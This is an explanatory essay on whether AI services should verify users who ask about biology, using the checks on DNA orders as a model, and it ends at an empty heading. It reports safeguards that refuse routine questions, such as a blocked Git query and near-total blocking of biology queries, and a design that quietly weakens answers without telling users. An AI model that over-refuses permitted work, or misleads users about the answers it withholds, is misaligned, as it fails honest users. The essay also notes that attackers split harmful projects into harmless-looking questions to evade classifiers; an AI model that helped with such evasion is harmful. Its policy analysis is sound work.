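# When to verify AI users who ask about biology: gene synthesis checks as a model

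## How gene synthesis companies check orders and customers

Companies that make DNA to order check every customer's identity, but they fully examine a customer's scientific reasons mainly when the order matches a dangerous sequence. AI services that answer questions about biology could likewise review a user when an automated system flags a query, or they could verify users before they ask anything. Verifying users in advance has some appeal because someone with a harmful purpose can ask an ordinary question.

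Gene synthesis means making DNA or RNA to a sequence that a customer specifies. DNA and RNA are nucleic acids, long chains of four kinds of chemical unit called nucleotides. The order of the nucleotides carries the instructions for making proteins or, in a virus, for making more of the virus. A researcher who wants a gene can send its sequence to a company, called a provider, which builds the molecule and ships it. The researcher no longer has to obtain an organism that carries the gene. Laboratories in medicine and agriculture rely on these products for a lot of routine work.

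The same convenience has worried governments for more than twenty years. In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook showed that they could make a working poliovirus from synthetic nucleic acids alone. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that the result did not much surprise specialists, but that it changed the policy debate because the scientists had not needed a live virus to start from.

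An order for DNA is a natural place to step in because the sequences of many pathogens are already in public databases and can't be withdrawn. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe synthesis as the point where a digital sequence becomes physical material, and they report that researchers still regard it as the key place to intercept misuse. An order also gives the company the exact sequence, a name and a delivery address before anything ships. Control matters elsewhere too. In a *Science* report quoted by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch.

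### An order, step by step

In October 2023, the US health department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) set out the checks in detail in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*. The guidance is voluntary, and one of its three stated goals is to minimize disruption to legitimate research, commerce and teaching.

Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene. The provider runs sequence screening, using software to compare the order with databases and find sequences of concern. ASPR defines these as sequences whose best match belongs to a pathogen or toxin on one of two federal lists: the Biological Select Agents and Toxins List, which restricts who may hold and transfer the most dangerous agents, and the Commerce Control List, which restricts exports. A sequence that also occurs in an unregulated organism or toxin does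 not count. ASPR recommends that, as soon as they practicably can, providers also include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even when they come from no listed agent. For a sequence to count as known, published experiments must have verified a direct and harmful effect on a host or, where no experiments exist, the sequence must resemble one whose function has been verified. ASPR concedes that a full database of such sequences may not exist yet.

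ASPR recommends a comparison method called Best Match. The software checks the order in windows of 200 nucleotides, or 66 amino acids when it compares the proteins that the order could encode (amino acids are the units of proteins, and three nucleotides specify each one). For each window, it finds the most similar sequence in the database. The order has a match if that sequence is a sequence of concern, however weak the similarity, but not if it belongs to a harmless organism. This is meant to reduce hits on genes that dangerous and harmless organisms share.

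When the guidance came out, the minimum length for screening was also 200 nucleotides. ASPR recommended that providers lower it to 50 nucleotides within three years, by October 2026, with a matching window of 16 amino acids for proteins. It also encourages providers to look at a customer's orders together, since short pieces can be joined into a longer sequence. Matching produces some misses and false alarms, but the criterion is explicit, so a provider can identify the database entry that caused a match and the part of the order that resembles it.

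The provider also checks that the customer is the person or organisation they say they are, whatever the software found. ASPR recommends verifying the customer's identity "for all orders" and encourages providers to compare the name with the government's consolidated list of people and entities under export restrictions. A customer on that list may need a licence or may be barred altogether.

If the order contains a sequence of concern, the provider tells the customer and begins a legitimacy review. ASPR describes this as a review of information that would authenticate the recipient as "a legitimate member of the scientific community". The provider may ask how the customer intends to use the material, where the customer works and who the biosafety officer there is. It may also ask for documents showing that the institution has reviewed and approved the research. For regulated agents, the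 institution can show that it is registered with the Federal Select Agent Program, which administers the select agent list. Other acceptable evidence includes a publication history, an ORCID number (a persistent identifier for authors), grant numbers, a business licence or a research plan. Legitimate use need not be academic, and ASPR gives developing and manufacturing diagnostic tests as an example.

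ASPR describes these items as things that "may be helpful". It specifies no required set and no passing score, so much depends on the judgement of whoever reads the file. ASPR also says that providers should keep to professional information, apart from the personal details they need to establish a unique identity. Customers who already know that their order contains a sequence of concern can voluntarily send the evidence with it, which saves both sides time and starts the review before the software has found anything.

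Finally, if the provider gets satisfactory answers to its questions, it fills the order and keeps a record of the customer, the sequence and the reasons for the decision for at least three years, or longer if that isn't an undue burden (ASPR suggests eight). If concerns remain, the provider should refuse the order and contact the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) field office. The records should include matches that turned out to be acceptable, so that a later investigator can see what the company approved as well as what it refused.

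DNA companies check customers' identity whether or not a sequence matches, but under the guidance they review legitimacy only after a match. People sometimes miss this difference, which matters for any comparison with AI. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name and the address of a house in London to buy a short fragment of the smallpox virus's genome, chosen with scientific advice to pose as little hazard as possible. Epstein and colleagues treat the episode as a warning to the whole industry. A working identity check might have stopped that order by itself, because the company did not exist. It would do little against someone with a real name, a real laboratory and a bad purpose, which is why companies also review legitimacy.

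The identity check is still useful when an order matches no sequence of concern. Providers need it to link orders from the same customer and review them together, and investigators who take up a case later need a name to start from.

### Machines and harmless matches

For benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, ASPR recommends that manufacturers verify the legitimacy of every customer, whatever that customer plans to make, and confirm that the machine suits the customer's needs. It also recommends that they sell only to customers who have arrangements to keep other people from using the machine. The 2024 federal framework built on ASPR's guidance. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's advice on compliance, the framework had manufacturers verify both the individual buyer and the institution, and the institution had to agree to help restrict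 access.

A provider can check the sequence in each order before shipping it, and a match can trigger a full review of the customer. A manufacturer selling a synthesis machine has no sequence to check, because the buyer will use the machine to make many sequences later. The manufacturer therefore has to do the full review at the time of sale or not at all.

ASPR recommends that manufacturers not only review the buyer but also build sequence screening into the machine, authenticate users, log what the machine makes and track the machine if it changes hands. If a machine runs only on the manufacturer's own reagents, the manufacturer should also review reagent buyers, including those who acquired their machine before the guidance existed. The benchtop rule therefore combines a full review in advance with continued screening afterwards, so gene synthesis policy has never relied only on reviewing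 customers after a sequence match.

A September 2024 revision of the federal framework let some harmless sequences skip the legitimacy review even though they match a regulated agent. ASPR's definition already leaves out sequences that also occur in unregulated organisms, and its guidance suggests that providers might develop a "pass list" of pathogen genes that pose no risk. Many genes in a disease-causing bacterium carry out routine cell functions, and each needless match takes someone's time. Participants at a 2008 industry workshop were already complaining of high rates of false positives, which are harmless orders that the software wrongly flags. A match therefore does not always lead to a review, and the provider may first ask whether the matched sequence could do any harm.

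### From industry protocol to federal policy

Gene synthesis companies began screening orders before the government acted. Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was one of the first to do so. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to test a program named Blackwatch, which compared orders with the sequences of regulated agents. A person had to follow up on any order the program flagged. Epstein and colleagues note that representatives of another firm, Integrated DNA Technologies, saw no standard approach to checking customers.

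Several people proposed more demanding designs. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church called for screening all orders and licensing instruments and reagents, with exemptions for users already approved for legitimate work on regulated agents. A 2007 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Center for Strategic and International Studies included the option of requiring officials at the customer's institution to verify that buyers were legitimate users. Much of the review would then have happened before any sequence match. Epstein and colleagues observe that such options have come up many times in the two decades since, but that no one has yet put them into effect.

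In 2009 a group founded by five German firms completed a code of conduct under which software would compare each order with public databases and human experts would determine the closest match. Expert labour was expensive and the price of DNA was falling, which probably helps explain why two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automated check against a fixed list. They withdrew it within months after critics objected that it was weaker than what many companies already did. On 19 November 2009 five firms, including those two, announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and a harmonised protocol for screening both sequences and customers. The protocol applies only to members. By Mehta and Hopkins's account, the consortium gave them common baselines for match thresholds, escalation and record-keeping, partly so that a customer refused by one company could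 not simply go to another.

The health department issued its first guidance in 2010. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that no national government had published screening guidance before. The 2010 guidance covered double-stranded DNA and recommended due diligence on customers and screening against the two federal lists. The 2023 revision extended the recommendations to all DNA and RNA and to the broader category of sequences of concern. It also addressed customers, resellers and makers of synthesis machines as well as providers.

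Neither guidance had legal force. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy partly changed this on 29 April 2024, when it released a framework that made screening a condition of federal money. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that recipients of federal funding for life sciences research could buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop machines only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers attested to their own compliance in a statement, which they either posted on a public website or gave to the customer and the funding agency. The framework divided the work as the 2023 guidance had. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) lists six actions required for compliance, and the one on legitimacy applies only to customers whose orders contain sequences of concern.

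The White House planned to introduce the framework in stages. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, providers were to screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more against the federal lists from 26 April 2025. From 13 October 2026, they were to lower the minimum to 50 nucleotides and also screen for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement came 15 months after that deadline.

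Two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describe the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening of 5 November 2026 (NSTM-6) in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Under the policy, recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesis machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will also test screeners and suppliers by simulating attacks, which is a much stronger check than relying on companies'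 own assurances.

A flag also has wider consequences than before. Under the 2023 guidance, if a customer explained a match to the provider's satisfaction, the record would normally have stayed in the provider's files. Under NSTM-6, the verified screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report concerns they could not resolve.

It is less clear whether the new duty to verify customers applies to every order or only to flagged ones. NTI lists the duty without restricting it to flagged orders. *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a briefing from the research training provider CITI Program, calls it know-your-customer (KYC) verification, a term borrowed from the identity and risk checks that banks must make on their clients. 王 writes of verifying customers' identity. Together, these accounts suggest an identity check on every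 customer, much as before. None mentions or rules out a full legitimacy review for customers whose orders are not flagged, and NIST has not yet written the standards for screening and verification.

### Who has to comply

As of December 2026, the rules that bind everyone in the United States are mostly older and narrower than the screening policies. The select agent regulations control the possession, use and transfer of listed agents, including some viral genomes and some nucleic acids that encode toxins. Export law controls what leaves the country. The 2023 guidance remains voluntary, and NSTM-6 will replace the relevant parts of it when it is fully in force in October 2027.

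NSTM-6 binds people and institutions that take federal life sciences money. Violators can lose funding at once and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy affects suppliers indirectly, since those that do not qualify will lose federally funded customers. It does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals, and an estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States runs without federal funding. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and NTI notes that the policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip the safeguards.

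Biosecurity specialists have mostly welcomed the policy, with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought that some key wording was vague and that the minimum length still left room for evasion. Gronvall objected that the policy covers new benchtop synthesisers, while many older ones are already in laboratories and manufacturers may offer to buy them back but do not have to.

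Two bills in Congress would close the gap for private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on 29 January 2026. It would require screening by all providers that sell to US customers, with audits and adversarial tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, which favours such laws. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither has become law. In mid-November NTI was urging the sponsors to merge the two bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the text. Industry support is unusually strong,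 and major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market.

Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of 2023. The European Commission's proposed biotechnology act would make screening compulsory for every business that makes or sells nucleic acids in the European Union, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. So far, though, only a small fraction of the more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026).

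### The counterparts in an AI service

An AI service has rough equivalents for most of these parts. A user normally reaches the model through an account, which may require only an email address or a payment card, well short of an identity check. Classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as harmless or hazardous, can examine the user's query, the model's answer or both. The model itself may also refuse, because its developer has trained it to decline certain requests. A flag is an automated signal that a query, or the account behind it, needs a closer look. Depending on the service, it may lead to a blocked answer, a human review or a suspended account. A classifier bases its flag on an estimate from wording and context, rather than on a match to a database entry as in sequence screening. An account also resembles a benchtop synthesiser more than a single order, because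 it allows open-ended use, although a company that runs the model on its own servers can still screen each query as it arrives.

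## The case for verifying AI users only when a query is flagged

Most people who use an AI service never ask it about pathogens. A company that verified everyone in advance would collect identity documents from millions of people who want help with code or email, to find the very few whose questions could matter for a biological weapon. Under risk-triggered escalation, the company opens a review only after a query is flagged, as DNA providers do after a match.

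Waiting until a query is flagged also gives the reviewer something specific to ask about. A DNA provider can ask why a customer wants a particular gene and judge whether the answer fits. A reviewer who vets users before they ask anything has only a general account of what they plan to do, and they may not know yet.

### Wybitul's access controls

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) develops a version of this design for AI. It opens with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone with a harmful purpose could ask it in the same words, so it is a grey-zone query, one whose harmfulness depends on who asks and why. A service that has only the text will refuse some legitimate users and answer some malicious ones. Users can also lie about who they are, so Wybitul wants evidence that is harder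 to fake, such as an identity document, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate.

The company first works with biologists to sort sensitive knowledge into content categories. Existing schemes such as biosafety levels, which set precautions for handling different organisms, mostly classify whole organisms or compounds. Experts would have to divide the knowledge about each one into smaller pieces and judge how often each piece is used for harmless and harmful ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some precedent, because its schedules list precursors as well as finished chemicals. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may be impossible to separate this way, if harmless work needs every piece of it too.

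Each category then gets a verification requirement. In Wybitul's illustration, basic biology is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and detailed knowledge of viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certification. The identity check would have a one-time cost of under $2 per user. It would mainly deter people and leave a record for investigators.

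When a user asks something, the system classifies the model's output, not just the question, and looks up whether the user holds the right credential. Wybitul considers three ways to do the classification:

- The company could train separate models with different knowledge, which is robust but might mean maintaining dozens of them.
- It could train one model with a separate module for each restricted subject. Anyone who kept a module from activating, to avoid detection, would also lose the knowledge in it. This is still only a theory.
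- It could run a separate classifier over the output, as companies already do. Such classifiers have to be fast, so they are sometimes less capable than the model they check, and attackers can exploit the gap.

Nobody had tested any of these for sorting answers into risk categories when Wybitul wrote.

The system's response depends on the level of risk and the classifier's confidence. If the classifier places an answer in a restricted category with high confidence, the system refuses and tells the user which verification would unlock the answer. In a borderline case, the system might let the model write the answer, log the exchange in more detail and run another safety review before the user receives anything. Repeated violations could lead to tighter restrictions.

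Unlike most filters, the classifier in this proposal only has to recognise a query's subject, not the user's motive, which I would argue is the proposal's best feature.

Someone who splits a harmful project into ordinary-looking questions would still face a check whenever an answer fell into a restricted category. The system's weakness is that a biosafety certificate shows who a person is and what training they have, but not why they are asking. A DNA provider that finds a match asks about the intended use, whereas Wybitul's system would only look up a credential.

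*BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse hazardous biology questions, recommends a similar division with stricter limits on the most dangerous content. Developers would remove that content from training data and refuse it to nearly everyone, verified or not. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could access a middle tier of content but would still face restrictions on the most dangerous regulated agents.

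### Whether honest users are no worse off

If a company asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, an honest user can either verify and get an answer or decline and get the same refusal as before. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement for users and adds that it need not reduce safety, because companies can make verification strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries.

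A lot depends on that last premise. If users can lift a refusal by passing verification, everyone who passes gets an answer, including dishonest people, whereas a flat refusal would give no one an answer. As with DNA orders, an identity check alone would not stop someone willing to use their own name.

Recent cases suggest that such people may be hard to screen out. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported on accounts whose work could have supported biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 30 days of activity and identified about 35 research efforts of potential concern. The people in its case studies were working scientists, and Anthropic could not be certain whether they intended harm. Working scientists can often provide an institutional address and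 a list of publications, so a check that looked only at credentials might well have passed them. Affiliation did help in one case, where The National (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the institution associated with a grant was one reason the research looked less innocuous. A reviewer who considers the institution together with the question can learn more than a system that only confirms that the institution exists.

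Companies can ask for much more than an identity document. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens restrictions for security professionals, has three tiers. For the lowest, applicants prove their identity, describe their work and accept the terms, and organisations also attest to certain security controls. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Only organisations can apply for the tier that covers authorised penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. A small firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent document such as a redacted test report. Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two weeks, but reviews are running late. Waiting two weeks leaves a researcher no worse off than a flat refusal would, but it is little help on the day they ask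 their question.

Some honest users also give up time and personal data and still don't get access. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing the identity check but being told the account was ineligible. Anthropic had verified the same person at once. This is a single complaint, but it shows that an honest applicant can fail. A few users may even lose their accounts, which is worse than a refusal, since Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists being under 18 and opening an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban.

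The argument also relies on the current refusals as a fixed baseline, although the company decides how much to refuse. Once verification is available, a company may find it easier to defend blocking a broad range of questions, and people who used to get answers would then have to verify. Wybitul accepts that verification has a real drawback when it covers questions that services now answer, but argues that the drawback is small in pathogen biology.

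### How many queries a check would touch

Wybitul puts an upper limit on that burden by imagining a deliberately crude system that requires verification for every pathogen-related query. It would affect 0.85% of queries.

The figure comes from the second version of the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of 1 million anonymised conversations from the Free and Pro tiers of Claude.ai, grouped by topic. Wybitul took the narrowest topics, kept those whose labels contained fragments such as "microb", "virus" or "immune", excluded those with fragments such as "nutri" or "agric", and added up the remaining shares. A similar count for all biology came to 2.98%. For comparison, Wybitul notes that Constitutional Classifiers, a filtering system from Anthropic, wrongly refuse around 0.5% of queries.

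The estimate is rough. The fragments include "neuro" and "cell", which match a lot of biology unrelated to pathogens. A conversation about a pathogen under another label would not be counted. The dataset also leaves out business plans and the API (the interface through which other software uses a model), and a lot of professional research may happen there.

The share of conversations that trigger the check is different from the share of users who would face it. If pathogen conversations were scattered at random, a person with 100 conversations would have a better than even chance of facing the check at least once. But these conversations are much more likely to cluster among biologists, clinicians and students. Most people would then never face the check, and biologists would face nearly all of it. Going by Wybitul's two figures, it would cover more than a quarter of all conversations about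 biology.

In the proposal's favour, a user verifies once and keeps the credential, so a virologist would lose some time on the first day and little afterwards. The crude system would be tolerable for biologists who can pass verification but much harder on those who can't, and the 0.85% figure doesn't measure how many are in each group.

### What sets off a flag

A company can flag a single query, a whole conversation or an account's history. Checking a single query is quick and can happen before the user sees an answer, but it uses the least information. In June 2026, OpenAI listed the content of the current request or response as one trigger for its additional biology and cybersecurity checks.

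Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers on its Fable 5 and 5.1 models check everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results. This gives the classifiers more context, but a user can trigger a flag with text that someone else wrote. An earlier request can also trigger another flag after the user has moved on, because it remains in the conversation.

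Even a whole conversation may not be enough to reveal harmful use. *Magnet* (2026) found that people can build up a harmful capability gradually over separate sessions, each of which looks harmless. It recommends that companies track what a user has enabled the system to produce over time. ASPR advises DNA providers to look at a customer's orders together for much the same reason.

OpenAI already uses account history in some of its checks. Its June help page listed a second trigger, a high volume of recent requests that its systems had identified as potentially risky. The additional checks could then run temporarily on every request from the account, whatever the subject. The 31 July version of the page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, omits this detail. OpenAI describes a slower process for developers who use GPT-5 through the API. An organisation that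 repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model.

An account's history can also count in the user's favour. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company is factoring in "account trust signals" as it tries to block fewer legitimate requests. Both uses of history depend on the account staying with one person. OpenAI tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, because otherwise the block achieves little.

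### What happens after a flag

The company can pause until the user verifies, answer with a weaker model, or answer in full and review the account later.

Pausing withholds the answer while there is still doubt, and it is Wybitul's default. It works only if the user knows about the pause. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 openly redirected biology and cybersecurity requests to a less powerful model, but that Anthropic had designed another set of restrictions to weaken answers without telling the user. A user who doesn't know that an answer was weakened has no reason to offer credentials.

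Switching a flagged query to a weaker model gives the user an immediate answer without requiring documents. Anthropic chose this approach for biology on Fable 5. When a classifier flags a query, Opus 5 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries from Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the model could provide significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that such people know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. An August update cut these switches by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, mostly benefiting people with health and classroom questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

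The dividing line moves as models improve. Opus 5 has no such fallback for biology, but its successor, Opus 5.5, is capable enough that Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's, and its dual-use questions are sent back to Opus 5. If a user turns off automatic switching, the conversation pauses so that they can edit the message or choose another model, but the pause involves no verification. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, so an honest user can be charged for a refused request.

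Answering first and reviewing later burdens honest users least and lets the company judge a longer record, but the user has the information before the review takes place. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”* (이, 2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal investigation into hundreds of questions about biological weapons and toxic substances that ChatGPT received after an upgrade in summer 2025. Some of the answers were detailed enough for a person with high-school knowledge to follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify investigators. A DNA company that finds a problem during its review can still decline to ship the order, whereas an AI company that has already answered can only limit what the user learns next or alert somebody else.

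### Flags that lead to an identity check

Cybersecurity has gone further than biology in connecting a flag to verification. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (April 2026) described asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about new configuration options in the version-control program Git. The tool blocked this apparently routine question, but the error message linked directly to the application for the Cyber Verification Program, as in Wybitul's design. However, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* separates work that verified users may do from activities such as writing ransomware, which Anthropic blocks by default and does not unlock through the self-service application.

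OpenAI launched a comparable scheme in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from someone fixing the code or someone planning to exploit it. Automated monitors look for suspicious activity, and OpenAI acknowledged that they might affect honest security work. A flag restricts the user, but an identity check starts only if the user applies. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily withdraw access on the API once suspicious activity passes a threshold, and users who want it back before a seven-day period ends must contact support.

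Trusted Access, which OpenAI now calls Daybreak, has also become harder to join. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key before they can start identity verification. Verification reduces the restrictions, but the system can still block, slow or reroute an approved user's requests.

Anthropic runs a separate identity check on some Claude accounts. Its stated triggers are broad: access to certain capabilities, routine integrity checks, and other safety and compliance measures. The user shows a physical government document and may have to take a live selfie, which typically takes under five minutes. After Anthropic updated the policy in June 2026, a staff member said the change concerned appeals and applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. Anthropic would not tell TechCrunch (2026) how many users that was.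 OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* is vaguer still, mentioning compliance and security but no particular trigger.

Age checks come closest to the full sequence of flagging a user, restricting what they can do and giving them the option to verify with a document. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they are active and the age of the account. If the system predicts that an adult account belongs to a minor, ChatGPT turns on protections for teenagers and invites the user to verify. Adults can keep using ChatGPT with the protections on, or remove them by submitting a selfie or a government document. Once they verify, OpenAI stops making predictions about that account. The chat platform Discord also estimates age from patterns and lets users correct wrong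 estimates.

However, adults whom the system mistakes for minors lose the full access they had before. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that many resented having to hand over more personal details to correct the mistake. Age is also unusually easy to verify, since a passport proves it, whereas no single document proves why a person is asking about a virus.

No law fills the gap for biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds no binding rules on verification for access to AI models, and *BioTIER* adds that developers have not systematically verified users for biological risks. Anthropic and OpenAI direct some blocked biologists to application-based programmes, but these are for approved organisations and their staff. Both companies let individual security researchers, by contrast, apply on their own. A biologist outside an approved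 organisation whose query is flagged can reword it, accept a weaker model if the service offers one, or write to customer support.

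## The case for verifying AI users before they ask anything

Risk-triggered escalation works only if something about a query, or the account behind it, looks suspicious. Someone who means harm and knows the field may never send a suspicious query. Up-front verification does not depend on what users ask, because the company reviews them before giving them any access.

### The argument, premise by premise

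The argument needs five premises. Most of them are empirical, so evidence could overturn them.

1. Honest and dishonest users sometimes ask for the same dangerous help in the same words. This is empirical, and Anthropic's uncertainty about the accounts it reported in September supports it.
2. A system that has only the words must treat those users alike. This is a matter of logic, since identical text gives an identical result.
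3. Facts about a person, such as their employer, training and supervision, are evidence of their purpose. This is empirical, and it is where the argument is most exposed, because the people in Anthropic's case studies were working scientists.
4. A company can establish those facts in advance at a cost that honest users will accept. This is also empirical, and it may be true of a tool for protein designers and false of a public chatbot.
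5. One missed case could do enough harm to justify checking many people who have done nothing wrong. How much a model would help an attacker is a question of fact. How much inconvenience that justifies is a value judgement.

If all five hold, a careful attacker will not send the suspicious question that would trigger verification. By the time their behaviour does arouse suspicion, they may already have their answers.

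The argument works best against a system that flags users for signs of bad intent. It is weaker against Wybitul's proposal, which requires a credential whenever an answer falls within a sensitive subject, however innocent the question looks. An advocate of up-front verification would also have to argue that some dangerous help lies outside every subject a classifier can recognise. That is uncertain for a chatbot that answers in text, but more plausible for software that designs new proteins or genomes, because a new design may not resemble anything on any list.

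### Everyone, or only those who want more

A company could verify everyone who uses its general assistant, or only people who want a more capable biology model or fewer restrictions. "Know your customer" can refer to either policy, but the first would affect far more people.

Under the broad version, someone who wants help with a cover letter would first have to prove who they are and, if the company also reviewed legitimacy, explain why they want access. An episode in June 2026 gave some idea of what this would require. The US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic switched the models off for all users because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. The government was concerned about cybersecurity,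 not biology, and nationality is a much simpler fact than scientific purpose. Even so, a company can't apply a rule about who may use a model until it knows who all its users are.

The narrower version has several supporters. *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes it for tools that design proteins or predict their structure. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends tiers of access based on each tool's risk, and criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user. The Center for AI Safety's *Biosecurity and AI* also calls for know-your-customer requirements for specialised models. Feldman and colleagues cite an earlier academic scheme by Egan and Heim (2023), under which suppliers of computing power would check their customers. That scheme would not cover someone who only chats with a finished model.

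Feldman and colleagues distinguish general chatbots from tools that could design a pandemic agent. They argue that large parts of the population have legitimate uses for a chatbot, but that a person who does not belong to an institution or do advanced biological research has little reason to work alone with such a tool, just as they should not work unsupervised with a live pandemic agent.

This distinction is getting harder to draw. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) reported that the company's general models could design proteins, and laboratory tests found evidence that designs bound to their targets. General models can also operate the specialised tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, may increasingly coordinate several such tools,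 from experimental planning to laboratory automation, making the tools' capabilities more accessible. A rule for "biology tools" would miss a chatbot that does the same work, so a company that wants the narrower version may have to restrict particular capabilities or settings.

### How institutions would vouch for scientists

*Know your scientist* proposes a check in three layers. In the first, a scientist applies through their own institution instead of directly to the company that runs the tool (the host). The institution, which may be a university, hospital, government laboratory or company research division, confirms the scientist's identity and role and vouches that the proposed use is legitimate.

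The host decides which institutions to trust. It might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research already under oversight, a good compliance record or previous dealings with the host. The requirements rise with the model's risk. They could be fairly light for a small protein language model, which learns patterns in protein sequences, and much stricter for a model that can design whole genomes. The host would also turn away anyone on government sanctions and export lists and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

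People outside these institutions need a sponsor. A university could vouch for a visiting scholar or an independent researcher, and a start-up could find an established partner or pay a third party to vet it. Feldman and colleagues regard a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. That seems hasty, since an institution may refuse simply because it gains nothing by taking responsibility for a stranger.

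In the second layer, software checks the sequences the model produces against known pathogens and hazardous functions. If there is a match, the host can freeze the output while a person compares it with the scientist's declared use, so a match does not lead to automatic refusal. Someone developing influenza vaccines will produce sequences that resemble viral proteins, and a reviewer would let that work continue. If a user who had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes produced the same sequences, the reviewer would look more closely.

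In the third layer, the host monitors each account over time for repeated flags, unexpected patterns of access and activity that doesn't fit the stated project. Once enough of these signals accumulate, a person reviews the account, with the scientist's institution where possible, before the host suspends anyone. A user who breaks the rules loses access, and an institution that keeps vouching for such users can lose access for all its staff. Hosts would also share a register of documented violations, so that a user removed by one host could not move to another.

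The division of labour resembles that of the Federal Select Agent Program, in which the government decides which agents to regulate and runs security checks on individuals, while registered institutions control day-to-day access. Feldman and colleagues think that hosts could start immediately by changing their terms of service. US funding agencies could later make such checks a condition of grants, and the government could vet individual researchers for the riskiest models.

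### Why the person comes before the content

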